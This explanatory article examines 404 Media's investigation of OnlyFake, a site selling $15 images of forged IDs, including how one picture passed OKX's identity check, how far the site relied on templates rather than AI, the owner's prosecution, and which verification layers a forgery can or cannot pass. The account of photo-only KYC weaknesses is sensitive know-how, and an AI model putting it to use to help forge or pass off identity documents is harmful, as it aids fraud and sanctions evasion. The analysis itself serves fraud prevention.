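# 404 Media's OnlyFake investigation into AI-generated fake identity documents

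## What did 404 Media report about OnlyFake, and how did it test the site?

OnlyFake was a website that sold images imitating scans or photos of identity documents, with no physical document behind them. US prosecutors later called such an image a "digital fake ID". The site became widely known on 5 February 2024 through 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*, an investigation by the reporter Joseph Cox. Cox found that for $15 the site would produce a realistic photo of a driving licence or passport within minutes, under any name he chose. He then submitted its image of a British passport to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, which accepted it as proof of identity. The site's Ukrainian owner, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in the US case in 2026.

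### The reporter and the rule he tested

404 Media is a young American technology publication, and Cox is one of its founders. The outlet's own biography of him, which appears beneath his later podcast on the case, *I Spoke to an AI Fraud Kingpin* (2026), credits his work with hundreds of millions of dollars in fines and the closure of technology companies.

He tested a rule called know your customer, or KYC, which requires banks and exchanges to establish who a customer is before opening an account. *Can Deepfakes Bypass Online ID Verifications?* (2024), by Intel 471, a security company that monitors criminal forums, explains that the rule is meant to keep money launderers, terrorists and other criminals from opening accounts. At a bank branch, a clerk can hold the customer's passport. But cryptocurrency exchanges typically have no branches, and many banks have been closing theirs, so the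 customer sends a photo and nobody at the firm handles the document. Checking a photo is also far cheaper for the firm.

Besides an image of the document, some firms ask customers for a selfie or a short video. The video serves as a liveness check, which tests whether the face on camera belongs to someone who is present, rather than to a photo or a deepfake. Other firms require only the image of the document, and *How to make a fake ID online, with Joseph Cox* (2024), a podcast from the security company Malwarebytes, treats this as central to the story. Many firms hand the work to an identity-check vendor, a company that examines customers' documents and faces for a bank or exchange.

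A picture of a passport can be worth money to a criminal. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) likens a convincing scan to a skeleton key, because it can be used to open a bank account, trade Bitcoin or rent a safe house under someone else's name. The picture has to fool both human reviewers and automated systems, and for a long time that took a skilled forger. Cox reports that before Nazarenko built the site, he could spend up to a week making a single good one by hand.

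### What OnlyFake sold

OnlyFake cut that week to minutes. Customers chose a type of document, supplied personal details and a portrait, picked a signature and paid in cryptocurrency. They could choose documents from 26 countries, including the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and several EU countries, according to Benzinga's *AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass Crypto Exchange KYC Checks, OKX Says Industry-Wide Issue*. Payments went through Coinbase's merchant service, though Coinbase was one of the exchanges whose checks OnlyFake's owner boasted of beating.

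OnlyFake supplied a background as well as the document, so the finished image looked like a snapshot of a card or passport lying on a carpet, a bedsheet or a table. 404 Media noted that many sites ask for this kind of photo. It suggests that the sender physically has the document, while a clean scan could come from anywhere.

A single picture cost $15. *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025), a history of the site written for Resistant AI, a company that sells software for detecting forged documents, lists bulk discounts that went as low as $1,500 for a thousand, or $1.50 each. Such discounts are aimed at people who want many accounts, much more than at a teenager who wants one fake licence.

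In public, the site disowned all such uses. Its terms of service restricted the images to films, television and web illustrations, Benzinga reported. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quoted an administrator of the site's Telegram channel as saying, "We are against fraud and harming other people." But the owner, who called himself John Wick after the film character, told Cox which financial companies the images could get past, information a film-maker would seem to have no need for.

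Several of the most quoted facts about OnlyFake come from John Wick or his advertising, and Cox's tests addressed only some of them. Cox found that the site worked quickly and produced convincing results. Biometric Update's trade-press article *A big-box retail version of synthetic ID has shaken some* puts the wait for his document at under two minutes. He did not confirm that "neural networks" made the pictures, and PetaPixel's *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included* repeats his observation that different documents lay on the same distinctive backgrounds, which appeared to be real photographs. The claim that a customer could upload a spreadsheet and receive hundreds of documents at once came from the owner, though the bulk prices are consistent with it.

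OnlyFake's advertised figure of up to 20,000 documents a day, which many outlets repeated, is best read as a boast about what the software could do. Nothing in the reporting supports it as a volume of sales, and a later figure counts against that reading. US Justice Department material on the case, which Antipov (2026) summarised for Russian readers in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, gives a total of at least 10,000 digital fake IDs. At the advertised rate, the site would have made that many in half a day. The two numbers do not strictly contradict each other, because the prosecutors' count is a minimum and "up to 20,000" is a maximum.

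### The test at OKX

In the first part of his two-part test, Cox ordered a California driving licence with a name, address, expiry date and signature he chose. The site delivered a picture of the licence on a fluffy carpet, which 404 Media judged highly convincing. 404 Media judged it only by eye, which gives little indication of whether a trained reviewer or detection software would have accepted it.

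Cox also submitted another picture from the site, the British passport, to OKX as a new customer would. Malwarebytes reported that the passport seemed to lie on a bedsheet and carried the name "David Creeks". Biometric Update read the same name on the California licence, so Cox probably used it for both. OKX accepted the passport as genuine and verified the account, according to the Spanish-language outlet CriptoNoticias. Cox never reported submitting the California licence anywhere, though some retellings confuse the two documents and wrongly imply that the licence passed OKX's check.

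This was a good test because the result did not depend on anyone's opinion. A working exchange, with a legal duty to know its customers and a commercial reason to avoid scandal, would either accept the passport or refuse it. OKX was also a pointed choice because, as 404 Media noted, the exchange had recently appeared in several court records over its use by criminals.

The public accounts do not make clear whether OKX also asked for a selfie or a liveness check. PetaPixel, Benzinga, Malwarebytes and CriptoNoticias all describe a passport image that got through, and none of them mentions a face check, but these are short retellings that could easily have left one out. 404 Media's follow-up article reported that John Wick planned to add a selfie generator, so at the time of the test OnlyFake sold nothing that would have met a request for a selfie. If OKX made such a request, Cox met it some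 other way. Whether there was a face check affects what the test measured. If OKX looked only at the image, Cox beat only a document check. A face check would have shown whether he resembled the portrait in the passport, but not whether the British government had issued it.

CriptoNoticias says that OKX verified Cox's account, but no outlet reports that he went on to deposit money, trade or withdraw anything. According to crypto.news' *Crypto exchange OKX accepts fake IDs for registering, report says*, an OKX customer support representative told the news site Protos that the exchange might not carry out real KYC procedures when a customer opens an account or deposits cryptocurrency, and that the check came when somebody tried to withdraw money. If that is accurate, Cox would have passed only a preliminary check and never attempted the real one. That would make the result considerably less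 alarming, since a launderer has to withdraw the money.

The claim calls for some caution because it is a second-hand report of what one support agent said, and because Cox did go through a process that OKX presented as identity verification and came out verified. Still, it was plausible that an OKX account could exist without a completed KYC check. According to the US Justice Department, the exchange let retail customers open accounts, move funds and trade without completing KYC until about November 2022, so the check Cox passed may have been fairly new for ordinary customers.

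### What OKX and Jumio replied

In a statement that Benzinga printed at length, OKX strongly denied that it "condones, accepts, or disregards fraudulent conduct". It said that its own teams and an outside partner were investigating, and called the abuse of AI for fraud "an evolving and industry-wide challenge". OKX did not dispute that the fake passport got through. It also assumed that AI had made the passport, which Cox had not been able to establish. That assumption suited OKX, because an exchange looks less careless if it was fooled by a new technology than by an old-fashioned forgery.

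The investigation does seem to have led somewhere. Former employees later said that OKX tightened its checks after the test, as Antipov relates.

The outside partner was presumably Jumio, an identity-check vendor that reportedly supplied part of OKX's system. Cox asked Jumio's chief technology officer, Stuart Wells, about the result, and trade outlets paraphrased his answer differently. Biometric Update said Wells blamed OKX's infrastructure, while crypto.news said Jumio praised the strength of its own process and declined to comment on OKX's procedures. Wells may have spoken generally about how customers set up Jumio's tools, which one outlet took as an accusation and the other as a refusal to comment, but this is a guess.

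Either the vendor or the exchange could have been at fault. A vendor may return a score for how likely a document is to be fake, and Intel 471 says that clients across the industry choose the lowest level of confidence they will accept. A fake passport can therefore get through because the vendor's software missed it, because the exchange accepted a low level of confidence, or because the exchange never sent the image for a full examination. Cox's test was not designed to distinguish between these causes, and neither company published information that would.

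### One exchange, or many?

Cox tried one passport at one exchange, and it worked. 404 Media clearly stated in its follow-up that there were two images and that only one was used, at a single exchange. A failure rate can't be calculated from one attempt.

One success against OKX's check shows little about how often OnlyFake's pictures would get through. Even if the check caught 19 out of every 20, a single attempt would still succeed one time in twenty. By the usual statistical convention, one success in one trial therefore rules out only pass rates below 5 per cent. OKX was also probably easier to fool than a randomly chosen company, because it was on John Wick's own list of companies that his pictures could get past.

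The test does prove that in early 2024 a $15 picture could get an account verified at a working exchange. That may be enough for someone who sells pictures by the thousand, because his customers do not need every attempt to succeed.

404 Media did not test claims that the documents worked at other companies. According to Benzinga, John Wick told 404 Media that his documents could pass at Binance, Kraken, Bybit, Huobi, Coinbase, OKX and Revolut. CriptoNoticias adds Wise, Payoneer and Airbnb to that list. Users of OnlyFake's channel on the messaging app Telegram also said they had succeeded at Kraken, Bybit, Bitget, Huobi and PayPal.

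Indra later went through such posts on Telegram and criminal forums and counted more than 50 companies whose checks OnlyFake's customers had "allegedly" beaten. The qualifier is warranted because the site's operators collected these posts, which usually included a screenshot of a verified account, and reused them as advertising. In earlier years they had given away documents in return for reviews. Customers whose fakes were rejected had little reason to post, and the operators had no reason to pass on their complaints. A screenshot is also weak evidence when it comes from people who deal in convincing fake images. Some of the reports are probably still true. Abhishek Mathew, a security researcher, told 404 Media that criminals were using the site to open accounts at banks and exchanges, and OKX is unlikely to have been the only firm with a check that a good picture could pass. But nobody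 outside the trade had verified a case other than the one at OKX.

Much of the coverage lost this distinction within days. Benzinga's article opens by saying that the fake IDs had passed KYC checks on "several" exchanges, and makes clear only further down that all but one of these cases came from Telegram. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry in its public database of AI incidents, titled with the first half of Benzinga's headline. *AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass Crypto Exchange KYC Checks* (2024) states as fact that the IDs bypassed checks at "major cryptocurrency exchanges", in a summary labelled "AI generated". In a Fortune column, *The next wave of fraud should frighten banks and crypto firms alike*, Roberts (2024) describes Cox himself fooling the checks at OKX "and at other sites as well", which does not match 404 Media's own count, though he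 also warned that the owner might be exaggerating.

Forged documents were already an old problem for exchanges. Unchained traced their sale on the dark web back to at least 2019. In May 2023, crypto.news recalled, the blockchain analyst ZachXBT showed that another exchange, Gate.io, had verified an account in the name of Kim Jong-Un. Cox's contribution was to show how little skill, time and money a forgery now took. Biometric Update made much the same judgement, since its industry readers already knew about the threat and only its sale to the general public was new to them.

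### The site goes offline

On Tuesday 6 February, the day after 404 Media published its article, members of a Telegram group for OnlyFake users were asking one another whether the website was down, and 404 Media soon reported that it had gone offline. The site's owner, Nazarenko, eventually confirmed that the article had frightened him. According to Cox (2026), in *An AI Fraud Kingpin’s Confessions*, he panicked when he saw it, destroyed his laptop and his emails, and bought a new phone because he wrongly believed the police were about to break down his door. The site was back by mid-April.

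## Was OnlyFake really using AI?

OnlyFake used some AI, but it mainly filled in templates automatically. Its owner added generative AI later for some parts of the picture, most probably the portraits. A document template is an editable image of an ID with the text, portrait, signature and background on separate layers, so software can change the name or photo and leave the rest alone. A generative image model is a neural network that produces new images from what it learned in training, so a site that relied on one would have generated every passport from scratch. The evidence for template filling is good, but it comes from the site's adverts, web pages and pictures and from its owner's statements, not from its software.

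### What the site claimed

OnlyFake announced on its Telegram channel that "the era of rendering documents using Photoshop is coming to an end", 404 Media reported. Forgers had long used Photoshop, an image editor, for this work. Indra found that the owners had been posting the same line on criminal forums since the summer of 2023, so it had been a sales slogan for about half a year before Cox wrote about the site.

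404 Media handled the claim carefully. It put "neural networks" in quotation marks in its headline and again the next day, when it described the service simply as "automated". Cox also wrote in the first article that 404 Media "has not seen evidence that the service uses generative AI tools".

The claim could have been true without meaning much, because many neural networks don't generate anything. Software that removes the background from a photo, for example, often uses one. OnlyFake's adverts from 2023, which Indra collected, offered this kind of background removal, along with tools to generate faces by age and gender, tools to generate signatures, and a built-in "AI editor". The site also advertised "generators", an even vaguer term that the business had used since 2021 for tools that produced the barcodes and coded lines of text on IDs. Ordinary software can do this, and other template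 sellers offered it too.

The speed of the service didn't require AI either. According to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a fraud commentator's summary of the criminal case, customers filled in a form, uploaded a photo and had the finished picture in under a minute. Office software has merged names from a spreadsheet into form letters for decades, and OnlyFake could have filled batch orders in much the same way.

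### Resistant AI's case against the claim

The most detailed argument that OnlyFake was mostly templates is in Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud*, a May 2024 article credited to the company's product marketing director, Joe Lemonnier. According to the article, each picture was a stack of layers, with the text, portrait and signature near the top, a blank version of the ID beneath them and a background such as a table at the bottom. AI might have made the portrait and signature, if the site's marketing was truthful, and templates supplied the rest.

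The best evidence in the article comes from OnlyFake's own FAQ. One question was whether a customer could download the finished PSD, Photoshop's layered file format. The answer was "No. In this case, you can steal all of our templates." This is more persuasive than anything in the adverts, because whoever wrote it was trying to protect the templates and had no reason to invent a Photoshop file. A generative image model normally produces a single flat picture without layers. However, Resistant AI gives no date for the answer, so it could describe an earlier version of the site.

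Indra's later history for the same company gives dates that support the argument. The operators opened their first forum accounts in the second half of 2020 and were advertising a group of websites by February 2021. The sites were an ordinary template farm, an online business that sells document templates or fills them in for buyers. They offered passports, driving licences, utility bills and payment cards, came with a manual on filling in the templates, and didn't mention AI. The operators registered the OnlyFake name in February 2022, but the earliest archived copy of the renamed site, from January 2023, looks almost the same as its predecessor. The AI features appeared in adverts for a new version, "Generator 3.0", which was online by April 2023.

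The operators' routine announcements also read like those of a template business. In August 2022 they reported fixing bugs in document generation, so the site was already automated months before it advertised any AI. That November they said they had "fixed" 120 identity documents from different countries, so someone was evidently correcting a catalogue of templates. Even the adverts for Generator 3.0 promoted more than 200 new templates.

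Resistant AI sells detection software, so it benefits when banks worry about forged documents. That interest does not obviously favour one answer, because the company says its software can spot both AI-made elements and template-farm products, and a scare about AI would have helped its sales at least as much. But it had already published a white paper on mass-produced forgeries, and describing OnlyFake as a template farm gave it a good example.

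A bigger weakness is that its two articles amount to one judgement, because on the question of AI Indra mostly repeats the 2024 article, in places word for word. The earlier article accepted AI portraits and signatures only if one took the marketing "at face value". In the later one, they are the two areas that "seem to leverage genAI", but Indra cites no new evidence for the firmer wording. Both articles also rely on Cox's remark that he had seen no evidence of generative AI, which describes only what one reporter could see from outside.

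### Nazarenko's account

More than two years later, the owner, Nazarenko, told Cox that he had started without AI. He altered scans of passports in Photoshop at his grandfather's flat, sometimes for more than 12 hours at a time, replacing the portrait and the coded text and matching the quirks of each type of passport. This was too slow, so he made templates, but he still had to fill in each document himself. He then built a website that put the customer's details into the template automatically. Generative AI became mainstream "a short while later", in Cox's words, and Nazarenko incorporated that too.

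In his Russian summary of the interview, Antipov adds that Nazarenko gathered material for the templates by offering money on Telegram for good scans of real IDs, especially American ones. Competitors later attacked the site and tried to steal the templates. They apparently considered the templates valuable, which would be surprising if the business's main asset was a neural network.

The account agrees with Resistant AI's on the order of events, and the dates fit reasonably well. Nazarenko, using the name John Wick, told 404 Media in 2024 that he had started making templates three years earlier and had been developing the generator since mid-2022. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two accounts were independent, because Indra drew heavily on forum posts by the site's own operators. But the archived web pages, which are a separate check, also show a template catalogue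 before any mention of AI.

Nazarenko's motives had also changed. In 2024 he was selling fake documents, and "neural networks" made them sound modern. By November 2026 he had pleaded guilty, served his sentence and was no longer selling them. He might still enjoy being remembered as a pioneer of AI fraud, but if he were exaggerating AI's role, he would probably have credited it with more than the final step.

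### Which parts of the picture did AI make?

Antipov writes that the team added neural networks to generate faces and backgrounds so that the photos would look real. Cox, describing how the site developed, writes only that Nazarenko incorporated generative AI, not what he used it for. Cox also writes that the documents appeared to lie on a sofa, carpet or desk and showed "people who may not be real", but he doesn't say in either phrase how the images were made. Antipov's sentence is a second-hand summary, so it should carry less weight than Cox's text.

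The evidence that OnlyFake used AI is stronger for faces than for signatures. The site advertised generated portraits in 2023, Resistant AI thought them plausible, and Antipov's account agrees, although all three accounts may go back to Nazarenko. The adverts and Resistant AI also support the claim about signatures, but Antipov does not mention them.

It is more doubtful that AI generated the backgrounds. Based on the evidence from February 2024, the site was probably reusing a set of photos. The recurring surfaces that Cox noticed looked like real photographs, and Resistant AI counted the background among the template layers. The site could have generated one carpet image and reused it, but it would have had little reason to do so if it could generate a new one for every order. Nazarenko may also have added generated backgrounds after Cox's test, since the prosecutors' case covers sales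 during 2024 as well.

Many of the pictures may have contained nothing made by AI. Customers could upload their own portrait and signature, and for those orders a template would have been enough. Neither Nazarenko's account of building the site nor Resistant AI's articles say how many buyers chose a generated face instead, or which model produced those faces. It is also unclear whether the British passport that passed OKX's identity check had a generated face.

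### How OnlyFake became "AI-powered"

*Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, a February 2026 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the service in some detail but never mentions AI or neural networks. It presents the case as new because the IDs were digital, calling the charges among the first of their kind.

This omission is only weak evidence that AI played a small part. Nazarenko pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, and prosecutors did not need to explain what software produced them. Still, the release does not support the headlines that followed it.

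Much of the press added the claim about AI itself. eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* opens with an "artificial intelligence-powered website" and puts the prosecutors' allegations under a heading about an "AI-Powered Fake ID Operation", which makes the use of AI sound like one of the allegations. Security Affairs' *Ukrainian hacker pleads guilty to running OnlyFake AI ID scam site* uses the label in its headline. SC Media's *Man pleads guilty to operating AI fake ID website OnlyFake*, which relays a report by the security news site Bleeping Computer, goes furthest and says that the site used AI to generate more than 10,000 documents. The prosecutors' figure covered all documents generated on the site, regardless of the method used.

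These articles appeared months before Nazarenko's interview, when the main source for the AI claim was still his own advertising. Biometric Update's *Guilty plea in OnlyFake digital ID scheme* reported the plea without repeating that claim. It calls OnlyFake a website that let customers generate realistic images, and mentions generative AI only as a wider development that makes forgeries harder to detect.

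404 Media's own language has also shifted. Its November 2026 podcast notes call OnlyFake "an AI-powered fake ID site", and its headlines call Nazarenko an "AI fraud kingpin", although Cox's newsletter introducing the interview still has "neural networks" in quotation marks. Nazarenko's statement that he added generative AI gives the label some basis it lacked in 2024. But "AI-powered" suggests that the service depended on AI, and he says he had an automated site before he added any.

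### Why the method matters

The two methods produce different errors, so a bank has to look for different things. A template reproduces a document's fixed layout and wording exactly, so if the forger has copied a real passport well, the small print is right in every copy, but any mistake he made is repeated too. OnlyFake "fixed" 120 documents in one update, and customers had presumably been buying the faulty versions until then.

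Unlike a template, a generative model can supply a new face or tabletop for each picture, but it could make errors in the small text and codes, where one wrong character can reveal a forgery. Resistant AI argued in May 2024 that models could not yet produce a whole convincing ID because they struggled with text, security features such as holograms, and consistency between attempts. It expected these shortcomings to disappear soon. Until then, it made sense for a forger to use a template for the lettering and AI, if at all, for the portrait.

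Repeated details can reveal template forgeries, so Resistant AI advises firms to compare incoming documents with one another and look for the same background, lighting or lens geometry. A reviewer who sees only one photo of a passport on a bedsheet has nothing to compare it with. An identity-check vendor that handles documents for many firms is therefore better placed to spot the pattern than an exchange checking a single new customer.

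The AI in OnlyFake may have mattered more than its share of the picture suggests, because someone who orders documents for a thousand invented people needs a thousand faces, which a template cannot supply. Resistant AI considered the combination of batch orders with generated portraits and signatures the real advance on earlier template farms. It pointed out that criminals could take names and addresses from a data leak that contained no ID documents and turn them into complete-looking identities. This is a sensible account of what the features made possible, but it depends on the generator having worked as advertised and bulk buyers having used it.

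## What happened to OnlyFake, its owner and its imitators?

OnlyFake was back online by mid-April 2024, about ten weeks after it disappeared, and the FBI soon made purchases from it. Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty in February 2026. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody. Meanwhile, other sellers of fake documents kept operating, including some that were probably bigger than OnlyFake.

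### The relaunch and the undercover purchases

The catalogue seems to have grown after the relaunch. In February 2024, the press reported documents from 26 countries. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York later counted passports from about 56 countries besides the United States, and driving licences from all fifty states. The two counts may have used different methods, so the growth isn't certain.

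Undercover FBI agents placed five orders in May and June 2024, according to Frank on Fraud's summary of the indictment. They bought a New York identity card, a New York driving licence, a US passport, a US passport card and a Social Security card. OnlyFake delivered all five as advertised.

The agents also had a conversation with OnlyFake's customer service that was probably more useful to prosecutors than the pictures. The site's disclaimer allowed customers to use its products only "as a joke for friends", but a representative gave one agent tips on getting the fakes past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. According to the indictment, Nazarenko also knew his documents were selling in bulk on forums that criminals commonly used. Antipov writes that Nazarenko admitted in his interview with Cox that he used to justify the sales by telling himself the buyer was responsible for what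 happened next, an excuse that is hard to sustain given that his own staff advised buyers on using the fakes.

Investigators still had to find out who John Wick was. Antipov reports that Nazarenko withdrew the site's cryptocurrency earnings through an exchange account in his own name. Most cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so investigators can often follow money from a seller to an exchange, then ask the exchange whose account received it. The FBI may well have identified Nazarenko this way, relying on the KYC rule he was selling a way around, although Antipov doesn't say so.

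Nazarenko was probably arrested in Romania around June 2025, a year after the last undercover purchase. When he was sentenced in late June 2026, he had served about 12 months, only nine of them after his extradition.

### Did the article lead to the prosecution?

The FBI made its first known purchase three months after 404 Media's article. Frank on Fraud suggests that the article led to the case, writing that "maybe" the FBI "caught wind of" Nazarenko after Cox's test at OKX, but he doesn't cite the indictment as his source. When they announced the plea, the New York prosecutors thanked the FBI, the Romanian authorities and the Justice Department's international office, but didn't mention 404 Media.

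That omission is weak evidence, since prosecutors often leave out how a case began. But the FBI could have learned of the site in other ways. Its operators had been advertising on criminal forums for years, and UN experts were apparently asking about it in the same month as the article. Cox's article gave the owner's alias but not his name, so at most it could have led the FBI to the website.

The article plausibly made OnlyFake a higher priority for the FBI, but neither the prosecutors' announcement nor Frank on Fraud's summary of the indictment confirms this. Investigators may also have lost some evidence because the article frightened Nazarenko into destroying his laptop and emails. After closing the site in February 2024, he reopened it, which allowed the FBI to gather new evidence through undercover purchases that May.

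### The plea and the sentence

On 26 February 2026 Nazarenko pleaded guilty to the single conspiracy count before Judge Margaret Garnett in Manhattan. The charge carried a maximum of 15 years in prison, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million.

He was due for sentencing on 26 June. The judge considered the year he had already spent in jail sufficient punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. That is one-fifteenth of the maximum, but the maximum is a poor measure of leniency because Congress sets it with the worst offenders in mind. The US attorney Jay Clayton said the man's product "puts us all at risk", but even his office noted that it had included the maximum only for information.

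In their public account, prosecutors described what OnlyFake sold and what customers could do with it, but they named no victim and gave no total for losses. That may help explain the short sentence, as may Nazarenko's guilty plea and agreement to give up the proceeds. It is unclear how much weight Judge Garnett gave to any of this.

Immigration authorities held him for another two months, Antipov reports, and deported him in August, although Law360's headline suggested he went home at once. He spent about 14 months in detention in total.

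### How many documents, and how much money?

Prosecutors counted at least 10,000 documents, which would have brought in $150,000 at OnlyFake's advertised price of $15 each. But Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, or $120 per document if there were only 10,000. Bulk buyers paid much less than $15 per document.

The simplest explanation is that OnlyFake made far more than 10,000 documents. That minimum may be only the number the New York prosecutors could prove from the records they had. $1.2 million would pay for 80,000 documents at $15 each, or 800,000 at $1.50, the lowest bulk price on the site's list. The table spreads each total over four years because the prosecutors' case runs from about 2021 to 2024.

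| Basis | Documents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors' minimum | 10,000 | 7 |
| $1.2 million at $15 each | 80,000 | 55 |
| $1.2 million at $1.50 each | 800,000 | 550 |
| Advertised capacity, used every day | 29 million | 20,000 |

Even if every customer bought a thousand documents at a time, the resulting figure of 800,000 works out at less than 3 per cent of the advertised rate.

Some of the money may have come from utility bills and payment cards, which Nazarenko's earlier sites also sold. These aren't identity documents, and prosecutors may have counted the income from them but left the sales out of the 10,000. Cryptocurrency he received in 2021 or 2022 may also have been worth more by the time of the plea. Both explanations are guesses, and either would lower the number of documents.

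The prosecutors also gave two figures for the money. They wrote that customers had paid at least "hundreds of thousands of dollars", a phrase the head of the FBI's New York office also used, but the prosecutors described the $1.2 million as the proceeds of OnlyFake's activity. The Washington Times (2026) reported the larger sum as the site's revenue, and Cox wrote that OnlyFake had made more than a million dollars. That reading is fair, since the lower figure is only a minimum. But the $1.2 million was not OnlyFake's profit, because it had to pay staff and run a website. The agreement to forfeit the money doesn't show that the government has collected it.

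### North Korean customers

The most serious claim about OnlyFake's users comes from Nazarenko's interview. According to Antipov's summary, a group of UN experts wrote to the site in February 2024 that North Korean IT workers were using it to get fake passports and driving licences. The documents helped them register with freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment services, so that they could get jobs under other names. The experts asked Nazarenko for information, and he refused.

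North Korea runs this kind of work as a source of state income. The workers pose as nationals of other countries and send their pay to North Korean agencies, according to *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The money helps fund the country's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven countries that tracks breaches of the UN sanctions, estimated in October 2025 that the workers had probably earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024. Each worker has a quota of at least $10,000 a month, so a $15 passport picture is a small expense.

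The letter presumably came from the Panel of Experts that the UN Security Council set up in 2009 to monitor the sanctions. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that the panel published 20 reports before March 2024, when Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its future. The panel disbanded that April, according to MLex's *North Korean cyber operations, IT worker activity laid out in monitoring report* (2025). If it did write to OnlyFake in February, it had about two months left to pursue the matter.

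The MSMT, which is not a UN body, took over the panel's task. Its 2025 report includes a table, based on information from private companies, of how North Korean IT workers build false identities. It lists six services that generate IDs, but not OnlyFake. This is weak evidence against Nazarenko's story, because the six are only examples and the FBI's case against OnlyFake covers sales only up to 2024. The New York prosecutors didn't mention North Korea either. They had an obvious reason to do so if they could prove the connection, since Clayton mentioned terrorism and hijackings in his statement.

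North Korean workers probably used OnlyFake. It was cheap, it sold the documents they needed, and Nazarenko gains little by admitting he turned away UN investigators. But his account doesn't show how many workers used it or how much they relied on it. They had other suppliers, and some made their own fakes. The MSMT describes one team based in China whose members put their own portraits onto images of Chinese identity cards they had found online. Sometimes they tracked down the card's real owner on LinkedIn and copied his work history too.

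### Rivals and imitators

Cox writes that OnlyFake was influential enough to produce copycats and that the FBI eventually shut down some of its competitors. The best-documented competitor had no need to copy OnlyFake, because it was in business at least as early.

US prosecutors allege that Zahid Hasan, a 29-year-old from Dhaka in Bangladesh, ran that competitor. A nine-count indictment against him became public in December 2025, two months before Nazarenko's plea. According to *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Montana, the indictment alleges that he ran online shops selling digital versions of US passports, Social Security cards and Montana driving licences from at least 2021 to 2025. It charges him with six counts of transferring false identification documents, two of false use of a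 passport and one of Social Security fraud. Each of the first eight counts carries up to 15 years in prison. No court has yet tested the accusations, and the prosecutors announced no arrest.

Hasan's shops allegedly sold templates that buyers could fill in themselves. A passport template cost the equivalent of $12, a Social Security card $9.37 and a Montana licence $14.05. Hasan's link to Montana was a buyer in Bozeman, who paid in Bitcoin on 13 May 2025. The US government seized three of Hasan's domains, and the FBI investigated him together with a police counterterrorism unit in Dhaka.

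By the prosecutors' figures, this was a larger business than OnlyFake. They allege that one of the shops, TechTreek, took more than $2.9 million from more than 1,400 customers over four years. That is about $2,000 per customer, enough to buy well over a hundred templates at the listed prices. Since one template can produce any number of fake passports, the typical customer was probably buying templates for many kinds of document, perhaps to resell them, or the shop was also selling something else. Either way, the average customer looks much more like a trader than like someone who wanted a single fake ID.

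The evidence that others imitated OnlyFake is weaker. According to Frank on Fraud, Resistant AI found that services in OnlyFake's style had already multiplied, and that several existing operations had more templates and visitors than OnlyFake ever had. Visitor counts don't measure sales, but the Hasan figures make it easy to believe that those operations were larger. The similar services may not have copied OnlyFake, because automated template filling was an obvious next step in the trade and several sellers could have arrived at it independently.

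The authorities have had trouble keeping these businesses closed. US authorities seized VerifTools, one of the six services on the MSMT's list, in August 2025, but it reportedly came back. OnlyFake's website was still online when Nazarenko pleaded guilty, more than five months after his extradition. Frank on Fraud doubted that anyone was there to fill orders and speculated that the FBI might have left the site up to catch buyers. A seizure can take away a seller's web address and sometimes his servers, but anyone who has kept a copy of the template files can open another shop.

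## How far does a forged photo of an ID get in an online identity check?

A forged photo of an ID can pass a check that examines only photos of IDs, but it can't by itself get past a firm that also asks to see the applicant's face live, reads the passport's chip or asks the issuing government whether the passport exists. How far it gets depends mainly on how many of these checks the firm runs. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that publicly available detection software isn't enough on its own to catch forgeries for firms that rely on inspecting the picture.

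### What each layer establishes

Suppose a man applies to a cryptocurrency exchange as Martin Hale, a person who doesn't exist. He has only a picture of a British passport that the government never issued.

The exchange, or its identity-check vendor, first checks whether the picture's layout, lettering and codes match those of a genuine passport, and whether anyone seems to have edited the image. If Hale's picture passes, the exchange knows only that it looks like a photo of a real passport. A good forgery can pass this check, as Cox's did at OKX. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on forged IDs (Das, Kumar and Ramachandra, 2026), reports that a purely digital forgery can be harder to catch than a physical one. A photo of a printed fake card has traces of the printer and the plastic, which a digital file doesn't have.

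A firm can make this inspection stricter by asking for more than a still picture. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, cites advice from Singapore's financial regulator that firms could request a short video of the customer tilting the document, to show whether its hologram behaves as it should. Hale could not film this video without a physical passport.

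The exchange may then ask for a selfie and compare it with the passport portrait. The forged photo of the passport can't meet that request, which is presumably why OnlyFake's owner planned a selfie generator. But a match shows only that the same face appears in the selfie and the forged passport.

A liveness check would show that the applicant is present, but not that he is Martin Hale. It can also fail, since the OECD incident database includes reports of criminals using deepfakes against cryptocurrency exchanges' liveness checks.

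Everything so far has come from the applicant. Reading the chip in a passport adds evidence from the government that issued it. The chip holds the passport holder's details and portrait, and the issuing state's digital signature. A forger can't produce a valid signature for a person he has invented, and a picture has no chip, so Hale's application would fail. The chip also makes the selfie more useful, because the exchange can compare it with a portrait the government has signed.

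Many firms don't read the chip, though. The customer needs a document with a chip and a device that can read it, and Das and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for many remote checks. They also mention attacks on chip checks, but these attacks require a genuine chip.

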